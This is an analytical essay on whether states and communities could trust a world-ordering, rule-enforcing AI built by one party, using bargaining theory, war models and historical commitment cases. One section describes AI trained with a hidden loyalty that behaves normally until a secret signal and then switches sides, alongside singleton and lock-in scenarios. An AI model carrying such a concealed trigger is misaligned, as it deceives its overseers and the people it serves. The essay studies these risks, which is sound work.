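# Why rivals would or would not trust a rule-enforcing AI that one party builds

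## What a rule-enforcing AI is and why its builder needs to be trusted

A rule-enforcing AI is one given the job of making every state or community keep a set of basic rules, and powerful enough to do it. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from proposals for a long-term future in which people with very different values stop trying to convert or conquer one another. A strict religious community, a free-market city and a commune without private property would each live as their members choose. The AI would stop them only from conquering their neighbours, building certain weapons or preventing anyone from leaving.

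The *builder* is the state, company or coalition that designs, trains and first runs a rule-enforcing AI. A *rival* is any state, company or community that would have to live under an enforcer it did not build. The *specification* is the set of rules, goals and priorities that the builder sets out for the AI and trains it to follow. Rivals may agree to the published rules word for word and still doubt that the specification matches them.

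### Where the idea comes from

The idea of this arrangement predates the idea of having a machine run it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, called it "the framework", a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He started from the observation that people differ too much for one society to suit them all, and asked readers to imagine Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Henry Ford sharing a single utopia. The communities can be quite illiberal, but the framework limits what they can do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, nobody may force or trick a person into joining, members keep a right to exit, and no community may try to take over the others.

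Real communities get in each other's way, so Nozick gave a central authority the job of stopping invasions, settling disputes that the communities could not settle peacefully, and enforcing the right to leave. He asked how anyone would ensure that this authority "does, and does only, what it is supposed to do", then set the problem aside, saying he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and on checks and balances. That was a fair answer in 1974, but checks and balances work by dividing force among bodies that can resist one another, and the communities could not resist an enforcer stronger than all of them together.

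*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Scott Alexander, 2014) tells a more vivid version. A wizard reveals an empty archipelago, and groups of like-minded people sail off to found colonies there. They form a united government, UniGov, whose army exists only to crush invaders. UniGov also stops one colony's pollution from ruining another, runs embassies where anyone can ask for a free ticket out, and makes sure that every child learns about the other colonies. Alexander did not offer this as a practical plan, mainly because the world has no empty archipelago and most people are too rooted to move. For trust, it matters more that the wizard has no wish to rule, no colony of his own and no favourites, whereas a real builder would be one of the colonies.

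It would also have many decisions to make, because the short list of rules leaves hard questions open. On the freedom to leave, Nozick asked what a person may take along, whether someone educated at the community's expense owes it anything, whether a person can leave to escape punishment, and what to do about children. Alexander's UniGov has to decide how much family pressure amounts to coercion, and whether to tax people who move away after an expensive public education. Whoever writes the specification answers these questions for everyone, and a biased answer may not look like a betrayal.

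In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off every threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The agency could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom suggested that people might hardly notice such a machine from day to day if it acted only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. Any number of groups could pursue their own ends under it. Nozick's framework with an AI as its central authority is a singleton of this mild kind.

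Bostrom also described how one might arise without general consent. A single agency makes a breakthrough in AI, gains a decisive lead and uses it to keep everyone else from catching up. Such a lead is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning one so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep doing so. A landlord who owns every house in a town and controls its building permits has something similar on a small scale, because tenants can't rent from anyone else in town and nobody can build a competing house without the landlord's permission.

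### Why permanence raises the stakes

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such an order could last a very long time. The paper, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they argue, people could store detailed goals without loss and build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they argue, it could last for at least millions of years.

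In rough outline, AI minds hold the institution's goals, including a rich understanding of what the founders meant. Error-correcting codes and copies stored in different places protect them from damage. When a new kind of case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and asks for its judgment. It can also give several copies different briefings and take a majority vote. The institution's economic power lets it watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competitor of similar strength or secretly leaving to settle space.

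Forethought claims only that all this is feasible, and mostly leaves open whether anyone will do it. It is confident that an institution could store its goals and defend itself against challengers. It is less sure that the goals would be pursued faithfully. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. It is most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, since an institution willing to freeze growth and technology could manage that.

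Among the goals that such an institution could preserve, the paper lists a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. The main difficulty for a rival is that the same methods would preserve a builder's private rules as well as they would preserve the agreed ones.

Some bad political orders have fallen to foreign armies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Others ended because a dictator died and the successor thought differently, the army joined a coup, or a new technology such as the printing press changed what people believed. Each of these events gave those who had lost power another chance. An AI institution with worldwide reach would prevent most of them, because its systems need not age, its automated forces would not mutiny, and no outside power would be left to intervene. Bostrom made a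 similar point about a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, where "all the eggs are in one basket." A badly run ordinary state loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and its reformers can point to better examples abroad, but a bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

A rival that accepts a biased enforcer may have no later chance to object. A state that regrets a treaty can withdraw, rearm or look for allies, but a community under a rule-enforcing AI can do none of these if the AI treats them as threats to the rules. Even a slight bias in how the AI settles border disputes, for example, would affect every such dispute for as long as the institution lasted.

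Permanence can come in degrees. Nozick wanted the details of his framework to stay open to improvement. Forethought points out that the founders could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more as they grew surer of what they wanted. They could also let an institution change only through a few approved means, such as democratic votes. Either course would help a rival, provided that the procedure for making changes works as the builder describes it. But that procedure is also part of the specification, so the same problem arises in *specification time*, the period before the AI takes charge, when the builder can still change what the AI will enforce and rivals can still resist it.

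### Promises that others can believe

When specifying the AI, the builder will promise to write the agreed rules and nothing else. Judging whether that promise is credible requires some distinctions from the theory of commitment.

A *commitment* is a promise about what one will do later. For example, a homeowner tells a friend in autumn that she will sell him her house in spring at the current price. She may mean it, but if prices double over the winter, she will have a strong reason to change her mind, and her friend can see that in advance. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because, when the time comes, the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. The homeowner can make one by signing a contract that a court will enforce.

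*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that a dishonest speaker would make just as readily. For example, when a job applicant says that he works hard, the employer learns nothing, even if the statement is true, because lazy applicants say the same. A rival needs *assurance* from the builder, the counterpart of a threat, which gives the rival good reason to believe that the builder will not exploit it.

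### Two obstacles to agreement

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) classified the ways rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would suit them both. He asked why wars happen at all, since fighting is costly and there should therefore always be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose that state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, that the prize is worth 1, and that fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides therefore do better than war under any division that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning and each side's costs are 5 per cent of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A between 75 and 85 per cent.

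Fearon found two convincing reasons. He also accepted a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, but thought it weaker. Powell (2006) later argued that the third reason is a case of the second.

One reason is private information together with a motive to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew things about its own army that Russia did not, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Rivals have the same problem judging a builder's intentions, because the builder will publish the same reassuring statement whether it wants a neutral enforcer or one that serves its own interests.

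The other reason is the *commitment problem*, which can arise even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Even though both know this, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone without a sheriff. In many everyday dealings, repetition solves such problems because a cheat loses future business. It fails here because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead and unable to retaliate. A rival that permanently gives up its power to resist is in much the same position.

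Shifting power creates a similar bind. In Fearon's model two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period's share at a fraction δ of the present one's. The rising state, A, would win a war now with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, and from the next period onwards with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. Once it is stronger, A will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and it has no way to bind itself to ask for less. The most A can do is to hand B the whole prize in the first period. B still does better to attack at once whenever

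δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

or in words, whenever B's coming loss of power is large compared with what war would cost it. Fearon's declining state need not fear a later attack. It fears the peace that it will have to accept.

The inequality holds only while A's later demand falls short of the whole prize, so it doesn't cover the extreme case of an enforcer that nobody can resist. Let *p*<sub>2</sub> be 1, so that A can take everything from the second period on. B can then get at most one period's prize from peace, worth 1. With δ at 0.9, the prizes from all periods are together worth 10. If B has an even chance of winning today, war is worth 5 to it, minus the cost. B gains by fighting unless war would cost it more than 4, which is two-fifths of everything at stake. This is the worst case, because it assumes a builder that takes all it can get, but a rival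 risks it if its only protection is the builder's word.

Fearon is more tentative about his historical examples than about his algebra. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. His inability to commit to stopping may have partly caused the war that followed. Fearon thought that German fear of growing Russian power combined with other causes to make war more likely in 1914, but doubted that it caused the war alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, considers how both of Fearon's obstacles apply to states racing towards superintelligence. It concludes that both, and commitment problems especially, add to a significant risk that one state attacks before a rival achieves superintelligence.

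Good evidence about what the builder wants would help with the first obstacle but much less with the second, because even a well-meaning government can lose office before the specification is final, or become more tempted to tilt the rules in its favor as its lead grows.

A rule-enforcing AI would hold rivals to agreements they don't trust each other to keep. Forethought speculates that parties who disagree might solve commitment problems by jointly designing an AI that embodies their compromise and giving it the military power to enforce it. Once the AI was running, nobody would need to rely on anyone else's word. But if one party builds and instructs the AI alone, the commitment problem arises earlier, because the others have to rely on that party's promise about the instructions before there is an AI to enforce it.

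While a rival can still resist, what could give it good reason to believe that an enforcer built by someone else will apply the agreed rules and does not secretly serve its builder?

That is separate from the alignment problem, which is whether anyone can make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Forethought says the problem is unsolved, suspects that enough time and effort would solve it, and warns that failure could leave misaligned AI systems ruling the world. The builder and its rivals would all lose if that happened, so they share an interest in preventing it. If the problem were solved, the builder could count on the AI to follow the specification, but a rival would still have to find out what the specification was.

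## When a rival would accept an enforcer it did not build

Suppose a state has good evidence that a competitor will be able to switch on a rule-enforcing AI within two years. The state can accept the enforcer, negotiate terms beforehand, build one of its own, or try to stop the project. Its choice depends on how likely it thinks the enforcer is to be fair, what it would gain from a fair one, and how much it would lose by fighting.

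### Four ways to respond

Great powers rarely let a competitor gain a large advantage unopposed, but it has happened. The United States did not go to war in the 1940s to keep the Soviet Union from getting the atomic bomb. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without a war between them, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war. In all three cases, the side that held back kept an army (Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear weapons), so it could still resist if things went badly later, but a state that accepted an unbeatable enforcer would lose that option.

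If the rivals negotiated first, they would have to agree on how the builder must show that the AI is safe, and on what the AI will then do. The safety terms may be easier to settle, because hardly anyone wants an AI that nobody controls. Agreeing on the AI's rules will be harder, even when they sound harmless. For example, an AI told to prevent global catastrophes would have to watch laboratories and weapons sites, and a system that can deflect an asteroid might also work as a weapon.

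Temporary terms can make a deal easier to reach. The countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones after five years, which helped bring in countries other than the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for the first project to build AGI. For a rule-enforcing AI, temporary terms help only if the AI will step aside when the interim period ends.

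A rival that builds its own enforcer no longer has to trust someone else's, but everyone else then has to trust the rival's. Two AIs cannot both overrule everybody, so building a second enforcer usually means a race.

A rival could use sanctions, cyberattacks or bombs to stop the project. States have tried all of these against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel directed at Iran, wrecked many of its uranium centrifuges. Sanctions helped to bring Iran to a deal in 2015, which the United States later left. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. Sabotage and sanctions tend to delay a determined state more than they stop it, and each step can lead to a worse one. The most extreme step is a *preventive attack*, which is meant to stop another party from becoming too strong later.

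A rival can also combine these options. A state that could plausibly go to war or cut off the supply of chip-making components can use those threats to bargain. Forethought thinks such a state might obtain a copy of the leading AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and so preserve a balance of power.

### How much risk a rival could tolerate

An enforcer is *captured* if it departs from the agreed rules in its builder's favour. Suppose the rival thinks the probability of capture is *p*. Compared with its present position, it would gain *G* under a fair enforcer and lose *V* under a captured one. If it fought instead, it would lose *c*, which counts both the damage and the chance of defeat.

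A rival that accepts can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pV*. A rival that fights gets −*c*. It therefore does at least as well by accepting whenever

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pV* ≥ −*c*

which is the same as

*p* ≤ (*G* + *c*) / (*G* + *V*)

Suppose a rival would lose 10 by fighting and *V* = 100 under a captured enforcer. If it has nothing to gain from a fair enforcer, it will tolerate up to a 10 per cent risk of capture. If it would gain 20 from a fair enforcer, the limit rises to 30/120, or 25 per cent. The limit falls quickly as capture gets worse. If *V* is 1,000, a rival with 20 to gain will tolerate a risk of less than 3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

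When *G* is zero, the formula reduces to *c*/*V*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) derives the same limit in one of several signalling games about how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty. The paper defines *p* more narrowly, as the chance that a government with no wish to dominate others will want to do so by the time it can.

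A rival may accept an enforcer that it would rather nobody had built. With *G* at 20 and *V* at 100, the enforcer leaves the rival better off than it is today only if *p* is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 25 per cent, the rival is worse off than today but still prefers the enforcer to a war.

The calculation so far assumes that the enforcer will work. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States is on course to get one. Such doubt makes acceptance easier. If *p* is 30 per cent, the rival in the example expects to lose 16 by accepting, so it would rather fight and lose 10. But if it thinks there is only an even chance that the AI will ever be powerful enough to enforce anything, its expected loss from accepting falls to 8, and it holds back. This doubt should fade as the builder nears success, so a rival that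 was content to wait may change its mind shortly before the AI takes charge, when an attack would hurt the builder most.

Patell and Guest also note that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. That would help with an ordinary lead in AI, but much less with a rule-enforcing AI, which may have orders to stop anyone from catching up.

### What the rival has to believe

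The single number *p* covers several beliefs, and the rival can be wrong about any of them:

- **The specification is the agreed one.** The builder could publish one text and train the AI on another.
- **The AI follows it.** An AI might pass every test and still have a *hidden loyalty*, a concealed disposition to serve one party against the purpose it was publicly given. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives a special signal, and then to switch sides.
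- **The builder has no second system.** An honest enforcer offers little protection if its builder keeps a stronger AI in reserve that is free of the rules. Patell and Guest raise the same worry about weapons designed to fire only in self-defence, since a state could secretly build others without that limit.
- **None of this will change.** A later government might rewrite the rules. Forethought thinks that the most obvious arrangement for a first AGI project would give its governing board the last word wherever the AI's constitution was unclear, and the power to amend it.

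A rival can be confident in each belief and still doubt that all of them are true. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, and the four are independent, it can be only about 81 per cent sure that all four are true. The remaining 19 per cent risk is too high for the rival with nothing to gain, but not for the one that would gain 20. To reduce the risk to 10 per cent, the rival would need to be more than 97 per cent sure of each belief.

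Treating the four beliefs as independent probably overstates the risk, because a builder that is honest about the specification is also less likely to be hiding a second system. If the beliefs were either all true or all false, the risk would be only 5 per cent. But because they are linked, one discovered lie would weaken the rival's confidence in all four.

Rivals that are behind in AI will find these beliefs hardest to check. Shulman noted that they have little ability to assess the leader's system themselves, and that the leader may refuse to hand over the system's weights because they are the source of its bargaining power. He compared the problem to Russia or China using Microsoft Windows. They can search it for flaws planted by the CIA and stop using it if they find one, but they can't be sure of finding them all.

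### Why a secure share might be enough

A hopeful argument for rivals accepting such an enforcer anyway is that the future holds vast resources, and most of what people want takes only a small part of them. A party that can have a secure share would therefore be foolish to risk it for a chance at everything.

The resources do seem vast. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) estimates that humanity could eventually reach between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars if no other civilisation is in the way. Even a rich economy on Earth could satisfy many wants with a small share of its output. In one of the paper's examples, the economy grows until 5 per cent of its output can give everyone alive $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care and entertainment. A second $40,000 would matter less to most people than the first.

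The engineer Eric Drexler based an argument on these diminishing returns in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and worked through it in a 2024 article with the same title. He measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same. If two parties each hold half of the world's resources, one of them might have to decide whether to share future growth equally or try to seize nine-tenths of the total.

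If the total grows by half, an equal split multiplies this party's holdings by 1.5, and a successful grab multiplies them by 2.7. On the logarithmic scale, the grab is worth more than twice as much as the equal split (0.99 against 0.41). If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split multiplies the holdings by 1,000 and a successful grab by 1,800, so the grab is worth only about 9 per cent more on the same scale.

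Suppose also that a party whose grab fails is left with only what it had at the start. It should then accept up to a 59 per cent risk of failure in the slow-growing world, but only up to 8 per cent in the fast-growing one, because it has much more to lose there. Both figures would be lower if failure meant nuclear war.

People seem to treat power in a similar way. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and otherwise control none. The average is the same, but those who gamble will probably lose their freedom. They also argue that, since nobody yet knows who will create superintelligence, most parties would gain from an insurance-like scheme that shares the proceeds. This is a reason to negotiate early, because once a clear leader emerges, it has much less use for the insurance.

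Parties with different values may not have to split things evenly. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) showed that people who disagree about ethics can make trades that each believes make the world better. For example, a person who cares about litter might agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to space. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted if people with conventional ideas of a good life had the Milky Way and a smaller group who want as much happiness as possible had every other galaxy within reach.

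The argument has two weaknesses when applied to a rule-enforcing AI. First, it works only if the rival's share is secure. If a captured enforcer could take the share back later, accepting is also a gamble, and the argument does not show how bad the odds are. Second, new wealth counts towards *G* only if the rival would not get it anyway, so a state that expects to grow rich from its own AI has less reason to accept someone else's enforcer.

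Such a state could still gain safety. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman pointed out that fast AI would squeeze centuries of events into a short time. If a civilisation has one catastrophic war every thousand years, and AI speeds up its thinking and technology a thousandfold, the next war could come within a year. He thought this would make people much keener on institutions that could permanently rule out war with weapons of mass destruction. A rival that shares this fear might value a fair enforcer highly, no matter how rich it expects to be.

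### Parties that would not settle for a share

Some goals do not have diminishing returns, or not in a way that helps. If two states each want to be the most admired in the world, at least one will be disappointed, however many galaxies they have. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits his argument, but thinks abundance reduces the problem, because some people can stay richer than others while everyone lives very well. He is less hopeful about the desire for power over others, which he says "remains problematic". A fair enforcer would stop people with that desire from getting what they want, so *G* may be negative for them.

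Other parties might want as much as possible of something. A group that wants to fill the universe with happy beings would value the last galaxy as much as the first. In the thousandfold example above, such a group would accept up to a 44 per cent risk of failure for a chance at nine-tenths of everything, while Drexler's party would accept at most 8 per cent.

Such parties gain less from trade. Forethought thinks two groups of this kind are unlikely to gain much from a bargain unless they can find something both value highly. Groups that resemble each other may do worst. If two religions each want everyone to worship their own god, neither gets anything from a compromise that it could not have got with its own resources, and either would find it easier to strike a deal with an environmentalist.

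Few people today have goals on this scale, but Forethought thinks more people might in the future. Once people are rich enough to have met all their ordinary wants, they may turn to wants that can never be fully satisfied. Negotiating early therefore has another advantage, because ordinary prosperity can still satisfy most of the parties.

Bargaining also encourages threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. A rule-enforcing AI could forbid such threats, which is another possible benefit. But Forethought doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, and those with the most to gain from making threats would presumably refuse.

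### A specification that favours nobody

Rivals might not mind who builds the enforcer if its specification treated everyone alike. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made an early argument of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His AI would do much more than enforce a few rules. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on whatever those wishes had in common. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting instructions.

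Yudkowsky asked what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build the first superintelligence. He supposed they were careful by their own standards and afraid of making a mistake. They might ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The best advice he might actually take is to distrust his present opinions, rely on what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world's wishes along with his own. The programmers should then follow this advice themselves. Yudkowsky said he would do the same, so enemies would arrive at the same design.

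In the thought experiment, everyone must propose a general rule without naming themselves in it. Another of Yudkowsky's characters, Dennis, thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Anyone else, unable to claim the world for themselves under this restriction, would advise the programmers to ignore him.

Yudkowsky knew that this would not satisfy everybody. He set aside projects run by people like Dennis or by people too sure of themselves to worry about being wrong, and asked whether the rest would have anything left to fight over. He answered, "I honestly don't know." Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed the politics of AI design too easily. A later summary of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI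 with complicated goals.

A list of basic rules is simpler, and it too could leave out all names. But impartial wording does not settle whom the rules should count. Forethought's discussion of votes in a multinational AGI project illustrates the problem. If each country had one vote, about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by increasing its population quickly, for instance by adding digital citizens. Each system treats everyone alike in one sense, but rivals would know in advance which one suited them.

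The larger difficulty is convincing rivals that the builder will install the neutral specification. Good terms raise *G*, but they do not by themselves lower *p*. Dennis could publish Yudkowsky's specification and install his own. If the specification favours nobody, an honest builder gives up little by letting its rivals take part in the training. It might still refuse, for example because it fears that they will steal its methods, but its rivals would then have reason to wonder whether it planned to install a different specification.

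### Strong rivals and weak ones

The acceptance condition depends heavily on *c*, and therefore on whether the rival can fight. Suppose the rival would suffer 5 in damage by attacking, and that a failed attack would leave it under a captured enforcer, a loss of 100. As before, it would gain 20 from a fair enforcer.

| Chance that an attack works | Expected loss from fighting (*c*) | Highest risk of capture the rival accepts |
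|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 25% |
| 75% | 30 | 42% |
| 50% | 55 | 63% |
| 5% | 100 | 100% |

The rival in the last row trusts the builder no more than the rival in the first row does. It is certain that the enforcer is captured, but accepts it because it would lose just as much by fighting.

A nuclear power is closest to the first row. It could attack the builder's data centres or threaten to, and it may have spies who can steal the AI. Forethought warns that countries outside the first AGI project might steal its weights, neglect safety to catch up, or launch strikes. It concludes that these countries should receive large benefits and believable assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. The builder has a selfish reason to provide both, which is to avoid being attacked.

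A rival company has no army, so it can do little except race, go to court or ask its government for help. A company that builds the enforcer also has a government, which can watch it and take it over by force. Other states must therefore judge both the company and the government behind it. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers, who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AI mastered the board game Go. The company was then based in Britain and had an American owner. A government that sees a company this way may doubt its promise to be neutral.

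A small country or a religious commune is near the bottom of the table because the builder gains no safety by reassuring people who cannot hurt it. Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project than all the world's countries together, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up so much power. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens matters much more than going from there to eight billion. The countries left out would get benefits and assurances, but a small one would have to trust the coalition to deliver them, since it could not threaten to make trouble as a large country could.

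For the same reason, a small community learns little from seeing the great powers accept an enforcer. Suppose the specification let every state with more than 100 million people settle border disputes with its neighbours as it pleased. The largest powers might all sign sincerely, after checking thoroughly that the specification contained exactly what they had agreed to, but their smaller neighbours would be worse off. Silence from the weak doesn't show that they are satisfied either, because they would accept a bad enforcer as readily as a good one.

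Weak communities do better when the same rule protects them and the strong, and when the builder can't easily write exceptions. Otherwise they depend on the builder's goodwill, which abundance would at least make less costly. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a state so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its income. As long as such a state gave something, it would hardly matter how generous it was. A builder that cared even a little about small communities might therefore treat them well, but one that did not care at all would have no strategic reason to do so.

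## The builder's temptation to cheat when writing the specification

A builder has less reason to be fair as its project advances. Early on, rivals can still bomb its data centres, cut off its supplies or race it, so it readily promises to write the agreed rules to persuade them to hold back. Once they have stood down, it needs nothing more from them. If it can still alter the specification then, changing a few words could give it an advantage that lasts as long as the AI does.

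Suppose the agreed rules forbid all states from keeping weapons of mass destruction, and the builder adds an exception for weapons that protect the AI's data centres. Because all the data centres are on the builder's territory, this sensible-sounding exception leaves the builder as the only state with such weapons.

### Working backwards from the last decision

Game theorists analyse promises like this by *backward induction*. They start with the last decision and work back to the first, asking at each step what a self-interested party would do, given what it expects to happen afterwards. Here the rivals first decide whether to stand down, then the builder finishes the specification, and then the AI takes charge.

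1. Once the AI is in charge, the rivals may discover that the rules favour the builder, but they can no longer punish it, so the bias costs the builder nothing.
2. When the builder finishes the specification, it knows this. If the agreed rules would give it 50 units a year of whatever it wants, and slightly biased rules would give it 51, it chooses the biased ones. By the same reasoning, it would rather have 90 than 51.
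3. When the rivals decide whether to stand down, they can work out what the builder will do. They therefore ignore its promise and ask only whether they would rather fight than live under biased rules.

A builder that cared about fairness for its own sake might keep its promise at the second step, but the rivals could not tell from the promise alone that it would.

Repeated dealings sustain ordinary agreements only if the parties care enough about the future. Suppose a country gains 5 a year from a trade deal and could gain an extra 10 by cheating once, after which the deal would end. It does better to keep the deal if it values a gain next year at more than two-thirds of the same gain this year.

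Under a rule-enforcing AI, patience instead makes cheating more tempting. Cheating doesn't end the arrangement, so the builder gets the one extra unit every year. Those units are worth a total of 10 to a builder that values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, and 100 to a builder that values it at 99 per cent.

Rivals might try to test the builder by standing down in stages. But a selfish builder that understood the test would behave well until the rivals had given up their last means of stopping it.

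### Why full information may not prevent a war

Rivals could know everything about the builder and still have reason to attack. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* makes this argument about wars in general. In most models that trace war to uncertainty, a state that knew what its adversary would settle for would always concede it, because fighting is destructive. Powell thought this gave an odd account of 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." A rival that studied a builder closely might also conclude that it could not accommodate the builder.

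Powell's explanation is that power can shift too far and too fast for any bargain to keep up. Two parties share a stream of benefits, and either can fight to secure an expected share of it for good, though fighting destroys part of the total. The party that is growing stronger can hand over everything today. Of the future, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it had taken as much as it could then win by force. The other party attacks if that is not enough, which happens when

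δ*M*<sub>1</sub>′ − *M*<sub>1</sub> > *T* − (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>)

*T* is the value of all present and future benefits. *M*<sub>1</sub> is what the rising party could secure by fighting now, *M*<sub>2</sub> is what the declining party could secure by fighting now, and *M*<sub>1</sub>′ is what the rising party could secure in the next period. As in Fearon's model, δ discounts the next period's benefits. The left side measures how much the rising party's power is about to grow, and the right side measures what the two parties would save by not fighting.

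In the earlier case of an enforcer that nobody can resist, δ is 0.9 and *T* is 10. If a war today would be an even contest and would destroy a fifth of everything, each party could secure 4 by fighting, and peace would save 2. The left side is 9 − 4 = 5, which is greater than the 2 saved by peace, so the rival attacks.

Peace becomes possible in this example if the builder's later power lets it take no more than about two-thirds of the total. The rival needs to be able to defend the other third after the AI takes charge.

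The speed of the change also matters. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory, and each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding and never fights, because each demand stops just short of the point at which it would rather go to war. A large enough jump in power, as when one side gains a vital mountain pass, can start a war. An AI that became able to overrule everyone within a few months would cause a very large jump in power. A slower change might avoid a war, but the rival could still lose its independence.

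Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Their objection is relevant to an AI project because bombing data centres would not erase what the engineers know, and a rival that expected to have to attack again every few years would gain less from the first attack.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why a rising state does not limit its own future power, as states have done by accepting demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes. A builder can limit its AI's power only so far, because an AI too weak to overrule the rivals could not enforce the rules on them.

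### A government strong enough to enforce is strong enough to confiscate

Governments have long faced a smaller version of the builder's problem. Weingast (1995) points out in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. People who expect it to do so will invest less, so the government itself would gain if it could limit its own power to take their wealth.

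*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) made seventeenth-century England the best-known case. The early Stuart kings often broke their word about money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and made the lenders renew it each year. They did not get their money back until 1628. James also offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. Judges offered little protection because the Crown could dismiss those who ruled against it.

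A reputation for honesty would have helped the Crown borrow. But North and Weingast argue that concern for reputation doesn't keep a ruler honest when his survival is at stake, because a king who may lose a war next year cares little about what lenders will think of him in ten years. A builder afraid of losing a race has much the same reason to care little about its future reputation.

The Crown's promises became easier to believe after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. North and Weingast attribute this to several safeguards, most of which would be weak or absent under an enforcer that nobody could overthrow.

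| Support | England after 1688 | With a rule-enforcing AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | It had to approve new taxes and changes to the terms of loans, and it could audit spending | Rivals have a veto only if the specification grants one and the AI respects it |
| Judges | The king could no longer dismiss them at will | The AI interprets the rules, and the builder trained the AI |
| Lenders | The Bank of England would have had to stop payments if the government had stopped paying it interest | The builder may no longer need anyone's money |
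| Threat of removal | Two kings had already lost the throne | Nobody can remove the AI or its builder |
| Enough revenue | Parliament voted enough taxes for the king to govern and fight France | A rich builder still has less reason to take what others own |

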